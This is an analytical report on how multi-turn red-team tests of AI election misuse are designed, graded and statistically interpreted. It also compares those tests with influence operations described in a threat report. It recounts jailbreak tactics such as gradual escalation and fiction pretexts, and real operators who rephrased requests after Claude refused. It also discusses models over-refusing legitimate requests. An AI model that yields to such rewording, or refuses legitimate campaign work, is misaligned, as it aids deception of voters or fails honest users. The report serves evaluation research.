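If ten new conversations succeeded as often as gradual steps, the number of attempts would be enough to explain the gap. If gradual steps did clearly better than both forms of repetition, their arrangement would matter. The developer can test whether the live exchange adds anything by comparing the model's reply to the pasted transcript with its last reply in the live conversation. The comparison should leave out the earlier live replies because the model replies only once to a pasted transcript, so it has only one chance to get a reply wrong.

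The test would have to be larger than Anthropic's current suite of 120 election conversations. A developer would need roughly 380 conversations in each condition, even if all were independent, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 4% and 9%.

Of these studies, Li and colleagues' comes closest to such a test. It used direct, repeated and gradual requests and a single grader, but it didn't try new conversations or pasted transcripts, and its goals came from general collections of harmful requests. Anthropic already has election scenarios, a simulated user and a rubric, so it would mainly need to add the direct requests and the transcripts.

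## Grading a whole conversation

A program can check whether the attacker in Anthropic's cyber test completed the task, but no such check exists for political posts, and publishing them may be lawful. A grader has to judge what the model should have understood and how much it helped, and reasonable graders can disagree about both.

Anthropic had helpful-only versions of its models run whole influence campaigns on simulated social media and scored the results out of 32. Opus 5's median score was 23.5 for a campaign to discourage voting and 26 for one to inflame social divisions. This scale also doesn't mark the point at which a campaign becomes dangerous, so Anthropic had to make a separate judgement, which was that the model would still need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign.

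### What Anthropic has published about its rule

Anthropic requires appropriate behaviour throughout a conversation, as judged by a rubric for the subject, but it hasn't published the rubric for elections. It also doesn't say who or what applies the rubric, although it says a Claude model grades its separate test of political even-handedness. Its policy experts read the conversations to describe how Opus 5 differs from Opus 4.8, but Anthropic doesn't report how often they agreed with the grades.

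The company also says that Opus 5 gave fewer "failure and borderline responses" than Opus 4.8, but doesn't explain whether a borderline reply fails the conversation. This could matter a lot, because in a suite of 120 conversations, changing six verdicts would move the score by five percentage points.

### One conversation under four rules

Suppose a model helps with the first four requests in the referendum example (the summary, the residents' concerns, the post and its five versions) and declines the last two (the life stories and the schedule). Its result depends on the scoring rule. Under two of the rules, it also depends on whether the grader thinks the model should have written the five versions.

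| Scoring rule | If writing the five versions was acceptable | If it was a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Any failed turn fails the conversation | Pass | Fail |
| Only the last turn counts | Pass | Pass |
| Partial credit: share of the six replies that were appropriate | 100% | 83% |
| Usefulness: share of the campaign's value that the model withheld | 30% | 30% |

The last row assumes that the whole campaign is worth ten points to an operator. The set of five versions is worth five, the life stories two, and the list of concerns, the single post and the schedule one each. The summary is worth nothing, because a local newspaper would have one. The operator therefore gets seven of the ten points. These weights are an illustration, and someone else might give four points to the life stories, two to the set of five versions and two to the schedule. The model would then have withheld 60% of the value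 instead of 30%, with the same responses.

Anthropic uses the any-failed-turn rule. Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues (2025) apply similar logic to a graded scale in *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming*. They had a judge model score each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5 and reported the highest score in each five-turn conversation. A rule like this catches a model that helps early and refuses later, but it gives the same result to a model that helps once and one that helps with everything.

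*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* uses a last-turn rule, counting the share of runs that end in a refusal. This makes sense when the harm comes from completing one final task. In the referendum conversation, the rule would give full marks to a model that writes all the posts and then refuses to draw up a timetable.

Partial credit requires a scale, and researchers disagree about which score counts as a failure. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, had three judge models score replies from 1 to 5. A 3 means general content that nobody could act on, and an attack succeeds only at 4 or above. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also uses a five-point scale, but it counts a 3 as harmful, defining it as some relevant information with significant caveats or gaps. A vague, heavily qualified outline of an astroturfing campaign could get a 3 on both scales, which would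 be a pass in *ADVERSA* and a failure in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

Graders also find it harder to agree on degrees of harm than on a simple verdict. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a study of persuasive attacks in Indian languages, measured agreement between people and a judge model with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether a reply was safe or unsafe, kappa was 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi. It was lower in all three languages when the graders used the full scale, as expected, since more grades allow more ways to disagree. Partial credit therefore gives a more detailed but somewhat less reliable score.

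Weighting by usefulness raises a different problem. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts requests by what a fully cooperative answer would provide. An answer is "operational" if it could act on the world, as a procedure, script or template could, and "inert" if it is a stance or explanation that exists only as prose. This works well for many subjects, but in an influence operation the prose is what acts on the world. For example, a resident's post would count as inert because it only expresses a stance, but it becomes operational when someone publishes it under five names.

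### The hindsight problem

A grader usually reads the finished conversation, but the model wrote each reply knowing only what came before it. For example, a user might ask for five versions of a post, then ask for help making the accounts that will post them look unconnected. A grader who has seen the second request will read the five versions as preparation for astroturfing, though when the model wrote them, they could equally have been sample posts for a campaign group's members.

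Kour and colleagues had a similar problem with automated grading. They wanted to score only the latest reply, without earlier harmful messages influencing the result, so they tried showing one grader just the attacker's objective and the latest exchange. It sometimes gave high harm scores to innocent exchanges, such as the user thanking the assistant and the assistant acknowledging it, apparently because the stated objective made harmless text look harmful.

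There is a good case for judging the five versions only by the messages the model had received when it wrote them, because it couldn't act on later ones. If developers count the reply as a failure and train models to avoid such failures, the models will learn to refuse campaign groups and anyone else who wants several drafts of a political message. The score would also depend on what the simulated user did later, so the same reply would pass if the conversation stopped at the fourth request and fail if it continued to the sixth.

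One argument for judging by the outcome is that the operator ends up with five usable posts, whether or not the model was at fault. A provider that wants to know how much its model could contribute to a campaign has to count those posts. Judging each reply only by what came before it could also give a perfect score to a model that always realises too late what the user is doing. The model did not have to refuse, either, since it could have asked who would be sending the five versions. A dishonest user could lie, but an honest one would lose only a few seconds.

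Anthropic took a middle position on the child safety conversation described earlier. It criticised Opus 5's detailed reply because the user's intent was ambiguous at that moment, not because of what the user revealed later. By that standard, the five versions were probably acceptable, because the user was likely to have an honest reason for wanting them and a wrong guess would do limited harm. The life stories are a harder case because most of the honest reasons for wanting five versions no longer apply.

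The two answers suit different purposes. To judge the model's conduct, and especially to decide what to train it to do, a developer should use what the model could have known at the time. To estimate the risk from an operator, the developer should count everything the operator obtained. A single pass or fail can't show both, so a test needs to record them separately.

To judge conduct without hindsight, the developer can cut the conversation after each reply and hide the rest from the grader. *TRACE* prepares its training data in a similar way, converting a T-turn conversation into T examples that each stop at the current user message. The grader also shouldn't see the simulated user's brief, because it reveals the goal from the start.

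Hiding too much from the judge causes the opposite error. Owiredu-Ashley's judges saw the objective and the current reply but no earlier messages. In the referendum example, such a judge would see the user's goal of deceiving voters, which the model couldn't see at first, but not the earlier messages in which the model wrote the posts for the accounts it was now scheduling.

### Refusals that help the user

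A model can decline a request and still tell the user something useful. Anthropic found that Opus 5 flatly declined less often than Opus 4.8 and more often discussed why a request was a problem, which the company considers an improvement. But it also reports that Opus 5 sometimes over-explained its refusals to help with coordinated inauthentic posting, which could help a user anticipate how platforms normally detect such posting. Mythos 5.1's refusal to write a roster of fabricated supporters, described earlier, had the same fault.

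Models may pick up this habit in training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled 256 examples from a public safety-training dataset and found that most of the refusals went on to give reasons. Anthropic may train Claude differently. Still, explanations are often useful. An honest user learns what to change, and someone who hadn't realised that inventing supporters was deceptive may reconsider.

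Many grading scales aren't designed for replies that refuse but still help the user. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reserves its safest grade for a reply that explicitly refuses and explains why, so a grader who follows the wording could give that grade to a refusal that also describes what platforms look for. A reply's tone may also influence graders too much. The paper cites a 2025 study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who found that opening a reply with an apology could shift model graders' preferences by up to 98%.

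A model might refuse to schedule the referendum posts but explain in detail why the accounts would look connected. The operator could then fix what makes them look connected, which may help more than a schedule would. A rule that grades only the last turn would count this as a pass because the model refused.

A better rubric would score whether the model declined separately from whether its reply gave the user practical help. An operator learns nothing new from a sentence saying that platforms remove coordinated fake accounts, but might learn something from a list of the specific signals platforms use to detect them. Graders would still have to decide how much of the information the operator could easily have found elsewhere, and someone who has investigated real campaigns would be better able to judge this than a general-purpose model.

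### How reliable model graders are

Reading thousands of conversations takes people a long time, so researchers usually have a model grade them. StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues published in 2024, includes a specialised grader that rates how harmful a reply is from 0 to 1. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used it to select 6,642 replies that it had rated as harmful during attacks on four open-weight models. People then graded the same replies and found only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches 78% to that number, but it also reports that the lowest harm ratings were the most common, so the percentages appear to be the wrong way round.)

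The researchers then tested four other specialised graders on a subset in which people had labelled half the replies harmful. On average, the graders did only slightly better than a coin toss. Agreement between graders was also a poor guide to accuracy, since on some requests they were almost unanimous and usually wrong.

These results make graders look worse than they would be in ordinary use. StrongREJECT had already marked every reply in the set as harmful, so the set contained few obvious refusals, which are the easiest replies to grade. One of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, giving StrongREJECT many chances to raise a false alarm. The graders were also older, specialised models judging single replies.

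False alarms can accumulate in a conversation test too. If a grader scored every reply separately and wrongly flagged 1% of the acceptable ones, a model that never made a mistake would still fail about 10% of ten-turn conversations. Anthropic doesn't say whether its grader scores replies separately.

In other studies, judge models agreed with people much more often. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behaviour, six people checked 90 replies, each for one specific violation. They agreed with the judge model 86.7% of the time and with each other 88.9%. Checking a reply for one violation is easier than grading whether a model behaved appropriately throughout a political conversation.

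*MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests models in conversations that include images, compared a judge model's scores with people's on 50 samples. For GPT-4.1, the judge's scores for safety awareness averaged 2.77 and 3.01 on two types of conversation, and people's averaged 2.81 and 3.00. But averages can match even when the graders disagree about individual conversations, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. This matters more for deciding whether a particular conversation failed than for comparing models by their average scores.

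The evidence from multi-turn attacks is less reassuring. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared the verdicts of two judge models with those of people on attacks against five models. The GPT-based judge's agreement with people was especially low on replies from DeepSeek and Qwen3. Two newer judges it tested differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave for attacks on DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. The choice of grader could therefore change measured success rates by far more than the few points separating Claude models.

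#### Political and fictional material

Political persuasion is probably harder to grade than weapons instructions. In *Say It Differently* (2025), two experts labelled replies as ethical or unethical and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.94). The study's two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5, did about equally well on clearly harmful instructions, but Qwen2.5 was closer to the experts on persuasive misinformation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also suggests that subtle propaganda may be considerably harder to detect than explicit violence, though it offers this as an example, not a measured result.

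Fiction can also lead graders to make mistakes. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) compared several kinds of grader with human labels. The graders often erred because they relied on superficial phrases, such as "sure", or misjudged harmful content in a fictional setting, such as a film. If the grader shares Opus 5's weakness to fictional requests, the test could miss failures in the conversations where they are most common.

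The best grader in that comparison was a system in which several models examine a reply from different angles over several rounds. Its estimate of the attack success rate was within 0.34 percentage points of the human figure, while a simple yes-or-no grader was off by 11.66. This is consistent with the finding that specialised graders can agree and be wrong, because the system reasons through a reply in stages rather than taking a vote among graders. It also costs more to run, especially on long conversations.

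#### Long conversations and related models

Kour and colleagues wanted a grader that could score a whole conversation without being affected by its length. One grader they tried, a small model that scored single exchanges well, did poorly on long conversations, where earlier harmful messages affected its score for the latest reply. They chose GPT-3.5 instead and checked several dozen conversations by hand, but they acknowledge that the method needs more thorough validation. Newer models can handle much longer texts, so these results are weak evidence about current graders. A developer could test its own grader by placing the same bad reply in short and long conversations and comparing how often the grader finds it.

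We also lack direct evidence on whether graders are lenient towards related models in this kind of test. Owiredu-Ashley notes earlier findings that model graders favoured their own output, and he used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 as both judges and targets to look for this effect. But he ran only 15 conversations, too few to settle the question. *Say It Differently* used GPT-4.1 as its main judge because it was testing Qwen models, even though Qwen2.5 agreed slightly better with the experts. This precaution doesn't show that Qwen2.5 would have been lenient.

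If a Claude model grades Anthropic's election conversations, any leniency would probably raise the scores of all Claude models. Comparisons between Claude models might still be fair, but a comparison with another company's model would not be. A grader with strict safety training might instead be too harsh, objecting to replies that a human expert would accept.

#### Political slant

None of these studies measured whether graders judge the same deception differently depending on which side it serves. Ruiz and colleagues found that most models expressed left-wing opinions more faithfully, which gives some reason to check, but they studied models as writers, not as graders. Anthropic's even-handedness test compares replies to 1,350 pairs of opposing political prompts, with a Claude model as the grader. This test could reveal a slant in the model being tested, but it might miss the slant if the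 grader shared it.

To check whether the grader is biased toward one side, a developer could take finished conversations about the referendum, swap the two sides throughout so that the invented residents support the flats, and grade both versions. If the grader failed one version more often, the difference would have to come from the grader, because the model's conduct would be the same in both.

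### Why the test needs legitimate conversations

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a set of harmful conversations, as it would on a list of harmful prompts. Kour and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own measure.

Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests shows how controls can help interpret refusal rates. It pairs 61 malicious requests with 61 that are legitimate or could serve either purpose. Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests, compared with 89.0% for Opus 5, but it succeeded on only 91.6% of the others, compared with 99.8% for Opus 5. This suggests that Sonnet 5, which would look safer on the malicious requests alone, may partly have been more reluctant to help anyone.

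None of the published influence-operation test suites described so far includes comparable results for legitimate conversations. The legitimate prompts in Anthropic's election test and in DisElect are all single messages. Both scenarios in Anthropic's simulated social media campaign clearly break the company's rules, so that test has no legitimate campaign for comparison either.

Single prompts can't fill this gap. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* ran prompts from ten public test suites on six models and found that the older suites for over-refusal were close to saturated, leaving little room to tell current models apart. Single prompts also can't reveal suspicion that builds up over a conversation.

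Researchers have built suitable conversations for other subjects. *TRACE* includes training conversations that look risky but aren't. For these, a model wrote up to three earlier exchanges that escalate towards a harmless prompt on a sensitive topic. A similar control for election work would show whether a model reacts to deception or just to a conversation becoming more specific.

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, in which honest users make requests that look harmful, also offers a way to score such conversations. For each request, the researchers wrote a checklist of the harmless information the user needed, averaging 18 items. They scored harm and also counted how many items the model supplied at any point in the conversation. The count is more informative than a refusal rate because a model can avoid refusing and still be useless. Some models, for instance, repeated what they had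 already said after the user explained their purpose.

Zheng and colleagues also found that users who objected to a refusal without explaining themselves got less useful information, with no gain in safety. The controls should therefore include honest users who are irritated or bad at explaining, as well as those who politely state their purpose.

For the referendum, the harmful conversation and its control could begin with the same four requests and replies. In the control, the user then explains that the five versions are sample posts for members of a residents' group, who will publish them under their own names. The user also asks for a posting schedule that the group will announce openly. The model should help throughout the control, but in the harmful conversation it should stop helping when the deception becomes clear.

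This pairing also helps with the hindsight problem. The two conversations are identical at the fourth request, so the model can't treat the operator and the residents' group differently. A grader who fails the reply in one conversation and passes it in the other is using information the model didn't have. Anyone who wants the model to refuse the operator at that point must accept that it will also refuse the residents' group.

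## What the final percentage can support

If Anthropic ran its election suite on Opus 5 again, the simulated user and the model would write different messages, and the score might be 89% or 94% instead of 91%. A margin of error describes this chance variation. For a share p of n independent conversations, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 91%, that comes to 5.1 percentage points for 120 conversations and 3.6 points for 240.

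These two figures explain why the margins differ in the system card for Opus 5, where Anthropic reports 91% plus or minus 4 points on the API and 91% plus or minus 5 points on claude.ai. On the API, users can turn thinking on or off, and Anthropic combines the results from both settings, which would make 240 conversations. On claude.ai, Opus 5 always thinks, which leaves 120. The same reasoning reproduces all nine margins in the card for election conversations, from 3 points for Opus 4.8 on claude.ai to 6 for Fable 5 on the API.

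Anthropic doesn't explain in the card how it calculated the margins, but this formula matched in all nine cases. That suggests the company used it and therefore treated every conversation as independent of the others.

Even when conversations are independent, the formula slightly overstates the precision of the score in a test of this size. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests whose true scores they knew. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

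The formula also gives a margin of error of zero for any perfect score, although a model that declines 300 harmful prompts out of 300 could still fail about 1% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives that avoid this problem, such as the Wilson interval. For 109 appropriate conversations out of 120, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 95%, while the usual formula gives 86% to 96%.

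### Ten runs of one scenario

A bigger problem is that the conversations probably aren't independent. Anthropic ran each of its twelve election scenarios ten times. If a model handles one scenario badly, such as packaging a fabricated claim as viral content, it will tend to do so in several of the ten runs. Ten runs of one scenario therefore provide less information than ten conversations that each use a different scenario.

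Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. An r of 0 means that two runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and an r of 1 means that all ten runs of a scenario end the same way. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the number of independent conversations that would be equally informative.

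If r is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 120 conversations provide about as much information as 32 independent ones. The margin of error on a score of 91% then grows from 5 points to about 10. It would be 7 points if r were 0.1 and 12 points if r were 0.5.

Anthropic hasn't published r for this suite. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough comparison. It ran AI agents on the same questions, usually 64 times each, and found correlations between runs of 0.30 to 0.77 on a benchmark of reasoning and tool use, and 0.50 to 0.71 on one that required finding facts in several documents. By that standard, 0.3 is low. But Anthropic varies the user's persona and the length of the conversation, which should make its runs less alike than repeated runs of an identical question. Still, Opus 5's failures in several subjects were concentrated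 in requests presented as mock-ups or fiction, so r is unlikely to be close to zero if only some election scenarios use those pretexts.

Miller, an Anthropic researcher, recommends correcting for this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which calculates margins for Anthropic models on tests whose questions come in related groups. The corrected margin was three times the uncorrected one on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly twice as large on a set of arithmetic problems translated into several languages. Miller advises researchers to publish the number of groups as well as the number of questions. The Opus 5 card gives both numbers for the election suite, which makes these calculations possible, but its margins don't appear to include the correction.

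Even the corrected margins may be too narrow here, because twelve groups are very few. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, corrected margins were too narrow when there was little data. Only a method that explicitly modelled the differences between groups gave intervals of the right width at every size they tried.

The choice between a five-point and a ten-point margin also depends on what someone wants to know. Five points would be enough to predict the result if Anthropic reran the same twelve scenarios, because their difficulty would stay the same and only the variation between runs would matter. But most readers want to know how Opus 5 handles attempts at election misuse in general, and for that ten points is better, because the company's experts could have written twelve other scenarios that were easier or harder.

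### More scenarios or more runs

Adding runs of the same scenarios helps surprisingly little. The table assumes r = 0.3 and a score of 91%.

| Design | Conversations | Equivalent independent conversations | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 scenarios, 10 runs each | 120 | 32 | 9.8 points |
| 12 scenarios, 20 runs each | 240 | 36 | 9.4 points |
| 12 scenarios, 100 runs each | 1,200 | 39 | 9.0 points |
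| 24 scenarios, 5 runs each | 120 | 55 | 7.6 points |
| 40 scenarios, 3 runs each | 120 | 75 | 6.5 points |
| 120 scenarios, 1 run each | 120 | 120 | 5.1 points |

However many times a scenario is run, its results can't be worth more than 1/r independent conversations. That limit is 3.3 here, or 40 for all twelve scenarios. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that the limit is very low when a model rates the same item repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A developer who had the same grader judge each conversation ten times might therefore gain little from the nine extra ratings.

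The second row of the table also casts doubt on the 4-point margin for Opus 5 on the API. Combining the two thinking settings doubles the number of conversations but adds no scenarios, so at r = 0.3 the margin would barely change.

Mustahsan and colleagues also conclude that a fixed number of runs is better spread over more questions than used to repeat a few. In their example, 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with forty runs each. A developer has a practical reason to repeat old scenarios instead, because a computer can do that, while a policy expert has to write each new one. Repeated runs also help estimate how often the model fails in each scenario.

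### Which differences between models are distinguishable

The margin for a difference between two scores is larger than the margin for either score. In the table of results near the start of this report, the largest gap between two models in the same setting is six points, between Fable 5 (93%) and Sonnet 5 (87%) on claude.ai. If Anthropic ran as many conversations as in July, the margin for that difference would be about 6.2 points even if every conversation were independent. So the table doesn't reliably show a difference between any two models.

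One pair of models in the July card passes this test. Anthropic reported 93% for Opus 4.8 and 87% for Sonnet 5 on claude.ai, with a margin of 5.3 points on the difference. But readers can make sixteen such comparisons from the card, and about one in twenty would pass by luck even if the models were all equally good. Rounding may also have enlarged the gap, and accounting for similarity between runs could widen the margin enough that the pair no longer passes. Detecting a true difference between 91% and 93% four times out of five would take roughly 2,900 independent conversations per model.

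Anthropic can compare the models better than its readers can because it has the results for each scenario. A hard scenario tends to lower both models' scores, so comparing them scenario by scenario removes much of the variation due to difficulty. In one of Miller's examples, where two models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance of the difference by a third. Here both models face the same scenarios, but the match is looser than on a fixed list of questions because the simulated user writes different messages to each model. If Anthropic published the differences by scenario, readers could see whether Opus 5 did slightly better than Opus 4.8 in nearly every scenario or much better in one.

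### What an average hides

A score of 91% on 120 conversations means eleven failures, but the risk depends on how those failures are distributed. Eleven scenarios could each fail once, or one scenario could fail all ten times and another once.

In the first case, an operator would need about ten attempts to get help with any task, and wouldn't know in advance which attempt would work. In the second, an operator whose task matched the weak scenario would succeed every time, could reuse the approach for each new campaign and could pass it on to others. The developer could train the model on that one scenario or write a classifier for it, but would have no obvious place to start if the failures were scattered.

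The list of failures by scenario would also settle the argument about r. In the case where failures are spread thinly across scenarios, the estimated correlation is slightly below zero, and the published margin is wide enough. In the case where they are concentrated, the correlation is about 0.9, and the 120 conversations give only as much information as about 13 independent ones.

Researchers already publish this kind of detail for other tests. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives a failure rate with a confidence interval for each task, the correlation between runs, and a measure of how consistently repeated runs pass or fail. The consistency measure has to be read alongside the failure rate, because an agent that always fails a task is as consistent as one that always passes it.

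Ten runs are too few to judge one scenario. A scenario with no failures in ten runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 26%. The scenario with the most failures can also look worse than it is. If all twelve scenarios had the same true failure rate of 9%, there would be about an even chance that at least one failed three or more times out of ten. A developer should therefore rerun its worst scenarios before concluding that it has found a real weakness.

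### What makes two scores comparable

Narrow margins of error wouldn't make two scores comparable if they measured different things. Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are comparable and each test measures its quantity accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons that fail the first condition. In one, a new attack succeeded 89% of the time and an established one 31%, but the new attack counted as successful if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the established one got a single response. Taking the best of many responses can raise a score without any improvement in the attack. When they sent plain harmful prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers very random, 83% of the prompts worked at least once. The best of seventeen sophisticated attacks in an earlier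 study had reached 88% on that model with about as many tries, though with a different judge.

The same choice could greatly change the election score. Suppose each conversation independently has a 91% chance of going well. A company that counts conversations would report 91%, while one that counts the scenarios in which all ten conversations go well would report about 39% for the same model and conversations.

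Political requests are especially likely to fail the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from that earlier study, which had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly allowed. Much of the reported success may therefore have been ordinary help. An election suite with several such scenarios would make a model that behaves reasonably look unsafe.

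A comparison between developers can still be unfair when every model has the same grader, because the grader may misclassify one company's style of answer more often. In an example from the same paper, attacks actually succeed half the time on two systems, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

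#### Changes within one company's cards

Anthropic has changed other tests between cards besides those for influence operations. In June 2026, it substantially revised its conversation tests about tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5, and warned that older models' scores might differ from those in earlier cards. The Sonnet 5 card has no scores on the revised tests for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, because Anthropic had withdrawn both models in response to a US export control directive.

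Scores can also change without an announced revision. On claude.ai, Fable 5 scored 91% on election conversations in the July card and 93% in the September one. This two-point difference is well within the margin of error, but many of the gaps between models are no larger.

Anthropic combines results with and without thinking for models that offer both settings, and reports only results with thinking for models that always use it. The 91% for Opus 5 on the API could therefore be, for example, the average of 95% with thinking and 87% without. We don't know whether thinking matters that much in election conversations. It did matter in Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, where, without a system prompt, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 mainly in the setting without thinking. Someone using the API can choose whichever setting is more compliant, so it would be more useful to report the two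 results separately.

Anthropic's figures also describe the model without its production safeguards. A developer that tested its whole product, including classifiers that block suspicious messages, could get a higher score even if its model were easier to manipulate.

#### Whether the suite can detect a bad model

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends on the attack method, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the choice of cases, as well as on the model. Kaur also argues that a test is more informative the more its results differ between safe and unsafe models.

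If an attack works 90% of the time on an unacceptably risky model and 10% of the time on an acceptable one, a single failure raises the odds that the model is acceptable ninefold. If the attack works 85% of the time on acceptable models, a failure raises those odds by only 50%. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. Every model in the July card scored between 87% and 93%, but Anthropic has not published a score from a model known to be unacceptably risky for comparison.

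Anthropic could get a comparison score by running the election suite on a helpful-only version of Opus 5. If that version scored 20%, the suite could clearly detect a model that helps manipulators, and 91% would be reassuring. If it scored 80%, the simulated user would barely be testing the model.

### The effect of the system prompt

Anthropic says the claude.ai system prompt improved performance across its conversation tests, but the July card's election results show an improvement for only some models.

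| Model | API | claude.ai | Change | Margin for the change, if conversations are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 90% | 93% | +3 | 5.0 |
| Fable 5 | 88% | 91% | +3 | 7.7 |
| Opus 5 | 91% | 91% | 0 | 6.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | −4 | 5.6 |

None of the changes exceeds its margin, so the card doesn't show that the system prompt helps Fable 5 or that it harms Sonnet 5. By contrast, the system prompt raised Opus 5's score in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 21 points, from 69% to 90%, well beyond the margin of about 13 points. An effect of that size on election conversations would have been visible even with the wider margins that similar runs require.

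For Opus 5, the comparison also changes both the system prompt and the mix of thinking settings, because the API score combines both settings and the claude.ai score doesn't. If thinking helped and the system prompt hurt, the effects could cancel out and leave both scores at 91%. Testing the same thinking setting with and without the system prompt would separate the two effects.

The API score is more relevant to an operator who builds software to run many accounts, because API calls don't include Anthropic's system prompt. Such an operator can write their own system prompt, perhaps describing the work as fiction or market research, and neither column measures how the model would respond under it.

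### What a published score should state

Most of the missing information would be easy to publish because the developer already has it. The calculations are easy too. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that uses decades-old methods to calculate margins of error for grouped and paired results, and Bowyer and colleagues provide code for small tests.

A fair objection to listing failures by scenario is that operators would learn which approaches to try. A developer could avoid this by publishing only a number for each scenario and giving the full descriptions only to outside evaluators it trusts. Readers could still see whether the failures were concentrated in a few scenarios.

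A score from a conversation test should come with:

- the number of scenarios, what they cover and how many use pretexts such as fiction
- the number of turns in the conversations, and the turns at which failures first occurred
- the model that played the user, and whether it was an ordinary or a helpful-only version
- the attacker's budget, including runs per scenario, retries and any ability to rewind
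- the rubric, including how it treats borderline replies and partial help
- how often the grader agreed with human experts, separately for each model tested
- the number of failures in each scenario, separately for each thinking setting and system prompt

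## How the tests compare with real campaigns

AI companies sometimes publish threat reports on misuse they have found and stopped. These reports include what operators asked for, so researchers can use them to check whether simulated users behave like real ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models.

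The table summarises the campaigns as Anthropic describes them. Reach is Anthropic's rating on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Content in category 1 stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure.

| Operation | What the operator wanted from Claude | How the requests came | Refusals described | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | News scripts with set talking points, staff contracts, a scheme for scoring staff | Daily, with reused templates | To name real people as militants | 4 |
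| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | New articles and slanted rewrites of real ones | In bulk, in a fixed format | None | 2 |
| Turkish company's election platform for Malaysia | Voter targeting, software for about 1,000 fake accounts, false dossiers | As parts of a software project | Several | 2 |
| Four accounts writing for Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | As routine newsroom work | None | Not rated |
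| Three Iranian state-aligned accounts | Campaign plans, manuals, personas, messages | As office work, with users naming their institutions | None | 3 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Invented headlines and stories, descriptions for images | From a program, in fixed batches | None | 3 |
| Network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | Live chats in the name of a real activist, profiles of people in Iran | Through a shared agent with long-term memory | None | 2 |
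| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 posts | From a template, over several sessions | None | 1 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Briefings, testimony for the UN, files on politicians and journalists | With a standing file of instructions, over hundreds of sessions | None | 3 |

### Direct requests and reworded ones

Few of these operations resemble the gradual conversations in a multi-turn test. The referendum example was based on the assumption that an operator would have no reason to admit the deception. But the Kenyan operator openly told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people rather than a coordinated campaign, and Claude wrote them. Test prompts that state a harmful purpose openly may therefore be more realistic than they seem.

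It's surprising that this worked, because recent Claude models decline nearly every harmful election prompt in Anthropic's single-prompt test. Several things may explain it. Many of the posts praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, so the model may not have connected them with election misuse. The operator often supplied drafts and only wanted Claude to make them sound more human. Anthropic doesn't say which model the operator used, and an older or smaller one may have been more compliant. Threat reports may also leave out operators whose first request Claude refused.

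Anthropic describes refusals in two of the nine cases, and both times the operator tried another approach. In the Central African Republic case, the operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, and the operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources. Claude also pointed out that the scheme for scoring the radio station's staff gave weight to their politics, so the operator relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and kept the scoring. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified one document as material for political defamation. The operator negotiated milder wording and went on building the same system.

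Multi-turn tests reproduce this behaviour fairly well, since a simulated user can also respond to a refusal with a new pretext. It's harder to find examples of operators who began with innocent questions and worked towards the harmful request. The operator in the Central African Republic did most of the planning before sending Claude any prompts, and the Kenyan operator had already decided on the messages, so neither needed to start by asking what worries voters.

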